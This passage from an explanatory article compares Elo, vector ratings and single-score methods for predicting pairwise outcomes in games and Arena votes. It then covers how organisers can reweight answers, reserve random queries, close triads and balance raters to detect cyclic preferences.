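A richer model has more parameters to learn, and Tang and colleagues found that this drawback often outweighs the benefit of the added richness. They compared Elo with vector ratings by using each to predict games from earlier ones. They tested six games in addition to the Arena and Hearthstone comparisons reported earlier (lower values are better).

| Game | Games per player | Elo | Vector ratings | Best method with one score per player |
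|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.5713 | 0.5832 | 0.5689 |
| Renju | 50 | 0.6039 | 0.6109 | 0.5995 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.6242 | 0.6365 | 0.6209 |
| Go | 60 | 0.6443 | 0.6372 | 0.6321 |
| Chess | 125 | 0.6391 | 0.6387 | 0.6308 |
| Scrabble | 201 | 0.6730 | 0.6787 | 0.6730 |

Vector ratings beat plain Elo in chess and Go, but TrueSkill, which like Elo gives each player a single score, did better than vector ratings in both games. Hearthstone was the only game in which a method that allows cycles beat every single-score method. The StarCraft result seems to contradict Lee and Chen, but they used a different model on a selection of the players, and their test did not require predicting later games from earlier ones.

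Tang and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing the prediction loss into two parts. The first is the loss that remains even with the best possible settings of the model, and the second, again called regret, is the extra loss from not knowing those settings from the start. A richer model reduces the first part and increases the second. With a suitable, gradually shrinking step size, Elo's average regret per game is at most of order √(N/T) for N players and T games, even if the judgments aren't additive and the pairing changes.

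Simulations supported this explanation. With 100,000 games among 1,000 players, Elo predicted well even though the judgments did not fit the Bradley-Terry model, but the richer methods could predict better when the same number of games was spread over only 100 players. When players' strengths changed and ratings influenced the pairing, vector ratings predicted much worse, while Elo still did reasonably well. Methods that predicted better also tended to put more pairs in the right order.

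A richer model needs both plenty of data and a large enough cyclic part to outperform scores, as the Arena votes show. If the scores are off by e for a pair, the pair's own win rate becomes the better predictor after roughly 0.25/e² votes, when its sampling error falls below e. In the running example, a balanced fit is off by 17 percentage points, so eight or nine votes are enough. For the image generators, the typical error is just over one point, so it takes about 1,600 votes on the pair.

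### Weighting the answers

Organisers who want to keep a single score per item can correct the pairing distribution instead of changing the model. Arena already weights its votes. Gharat and colleagues' algorithm sets a minimum number of queries per pair, which has a proof for that algorithm's own target. Reserving random queries, closing triads and balancing raters are still mostly proposals for handling cycles, supported by calculations like the ones below rather than by experiments with cyclic human judgments.

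Because the fitted scores depend on each pair's share of the queries, weighting can replace the actual shares with chosen ones:

weight = target share / actual share

If one of three pairs has 10% of the queries and the target share is one third, each answer on that pair gets a weight of 3.3. Answers on the other two pairs, which have 45% each, get a weight of 0.74.

The loss of precision grows quickly as a pair gets rarer. The number of equally weighted votes that would give roughly the same precision is the total number of votes divided by the sum, over all pairs, of (target share)²/(actual share). The table applies this to 1,000 votes on three pairs, each with a target share of one third.

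| Share of the rarest pair (the others split the rest) | Weight of its answers | Equivalent number of votes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 | 620 |
| 5% | 6.7 | 370 |
| 1% | 33 | 90 |
| 0% | Undefined | – |

If nobody compared a pair, an organiser could use a model's prediction for it, but the result would then depend on the assumption that the weighting was meant to avoid.

Under adaptive selection, a pair's final share of the comparisons can also depend on its answers, which can bias the win rates. One solution is to record the probability r that the program had of choosing the pair at each step, and to weight the answer by the pair's target share divided by r. Each pair then contributes its target share on average at every step, whatever happened before. A program that always picks the top-rated pair can't use this method, because every other pair has a probability of zero.

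### Reserving queries for random pairs

The simplest way to keep every pair's selection probability above zero is to choose some of the pairs at random. If 10% of queries go to random pairs and the target gives every pair an equal share, no answer gets a weight above 10. In general, the weight is at most one divided by the fraction of queries that go to random pairs.

Reserving some queries for random pairs doesn't necessarily stop an adaptive rule from skipping the same pair indefinitely. In the earlier example, the organiser asks only about pairs whose scores differ by less than 1, starts with AB and BC, and never asks about AC. With 10% of queries reserved for random pairs, AC gets 3.3% of all queries. The long-run score gap between A and C falls from 1.69 to 1.43, still above the limit of 1, so the adaptive rule continues to skip AC.

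The reserve of random queries exposes the error, because the scores predict that A beats C 81% of the time but A wins only 40% of the random queries on AC. About ten random answers on AC have accumulated after 300 queries in total, enough to raise suspicion, and about 100 after 3,000. If the organiser also weights the answers and uses the weighted scores to choose pairs, the gap falls to 0.27 and the rule starts selecting AC again.

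Random queries also provide a fair test of the scores, as long as the organiser doesn't use them to fit those scores. Answers on pairs that the adaptive rule chooses tend to come from the region where the scores already fit. The organiser has to spread the random queries throughout the session, because queries at the end may reach different judges from earlier queries.

With many items, the reserve provides few queries per pair. For 20 items, 10% of 10,000 queries is about five per pair. These can show whether the scores are systematically wrong, for example about pairs that are far apart in the ranking, but they can't identify individual cycles.

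### Closing triads and balancing raters

To find a particular cycle, the organiser has to concentrate queries on complete triads. If only the top of the ranking matters, the top five items are a natural choice. They form ten pairs and ten triads. About 41 votes per pair, or 410 in total, give an 80% chance of detecting any one cycle as strong as the running example. This vote count accounts for the higher chance of a false alarm when testing ten triads.

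To estimate how common cycles are, the organiser needs to draw triads at random, preferably before anyone has seen the answers. Triads chosen because they look suspicious can't provide that estimate. The organiser could audit both kinds but should report the results separately.

Assigning raters unevenly can also create or hide a cycle. To guard against this, the organiser can have every rater judge the same pairs, or assign raters to pairs at random from one panel that stays available for the whole session. If the groups of raters are known, weights can also correct each group's share of the judgments on a pair, but this again reduces precision and fails when a group never judged that pair.

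Giving all three pairs of a triad to the same rater also helps identify the source of a cycle. A cycle in pooled win rates can come from groups that are each consistent but disagree with one another, or from individuals whose own preferences are cyclic. Complete triads from single raters would distinguish these cases if repeated often enough to average out mistakes. The organiser would then know whether to publish a ranking for each group or to choose one of the four targets.
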